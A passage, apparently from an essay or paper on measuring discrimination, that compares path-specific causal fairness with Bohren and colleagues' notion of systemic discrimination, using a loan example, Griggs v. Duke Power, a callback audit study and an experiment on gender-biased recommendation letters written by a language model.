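| Would repay | 0.375 | 0.160 | 0.215 | All paths, with S and repayment known: 0.365 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.22 | All paths, with S known: 0.38 |

Choosing income as the qualification has the same result as adding income to O and leaving its path out of π. The match fails for repayment because total discrimination compares two groups of people. The missing 0.010 is the spurious part that we created by selecting on repayment, and the economists' scheme includes it in systemic discrimination. (The 0.365 also depends on the threshold equations.)

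In the hiring example with no reference qualification, the company's total discrimination against believers is 100 percentage points, all of it systemic, yet every PCE is zero. With education as the reference qualification, total discrimination and every PCE are zero.

Bohren and colleagues want systemic discrimination to capture the results of discriminatory decisions made elsewhere, so a researcher has to say which earlier decisions are part of the system under study. If men and women choose different jobs because of how they were brought up, for example, the researcher decides whether to include those choices. The path race → income → loan, by contrast, carries every influence of race on income, whether or not any employer discriminated.

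An earlier draft by Bohren and colleagues illustrates the idea with the American case Griggs v. Duke Power. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. It applied the rule to everyone, so there was no direct discrimination, but it excluded black employees who could do the work but lacked a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. PC fairness can describe this case if we treat the diploma as a redlining attribute and there are no relevant common causes.

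The economists also measure systemic discrimination in experiments. In one, they sent fictitious applications to car-related businesses. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively black names. Among experienced applicants, the gap was 4 points. But experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round of hiring made it harder for black applicants to get any. The economists combined these results with data on local vacancies and a survey of how often callbacks lead to jobs, and found that systemic discrimination made up about half of total discrimination in the second round.

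The other experiment concerned recommendation letters that a language model had written for male and female candidates with the same résumés. Hiring managers saw three sets of applications:

| Set | Name on the application | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | A man |
| B | Female | A man |
| C | Female | A woman |

The managers assigned a 21% higher wage to set A than to set C. The gap between A and B, which differ only in the name, was small and not statistically significant, so nearly all the discrimination came through the letters. Moving from A to B changes gender along the direct path, and moving from B to C changes it along the path through the letter.

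This design gives the arrow from gender to the letter a definite meaning, because the arrow stands for a program that anyone can rerun with a different name. Researchers could give part of the arrow from race to zip code a similar meaning by testing how landlords and estate agents respond to applicants who differ only in race. They would then know how much of the arrow comes from those decisions, but not how much comes from other links between race and where people live.
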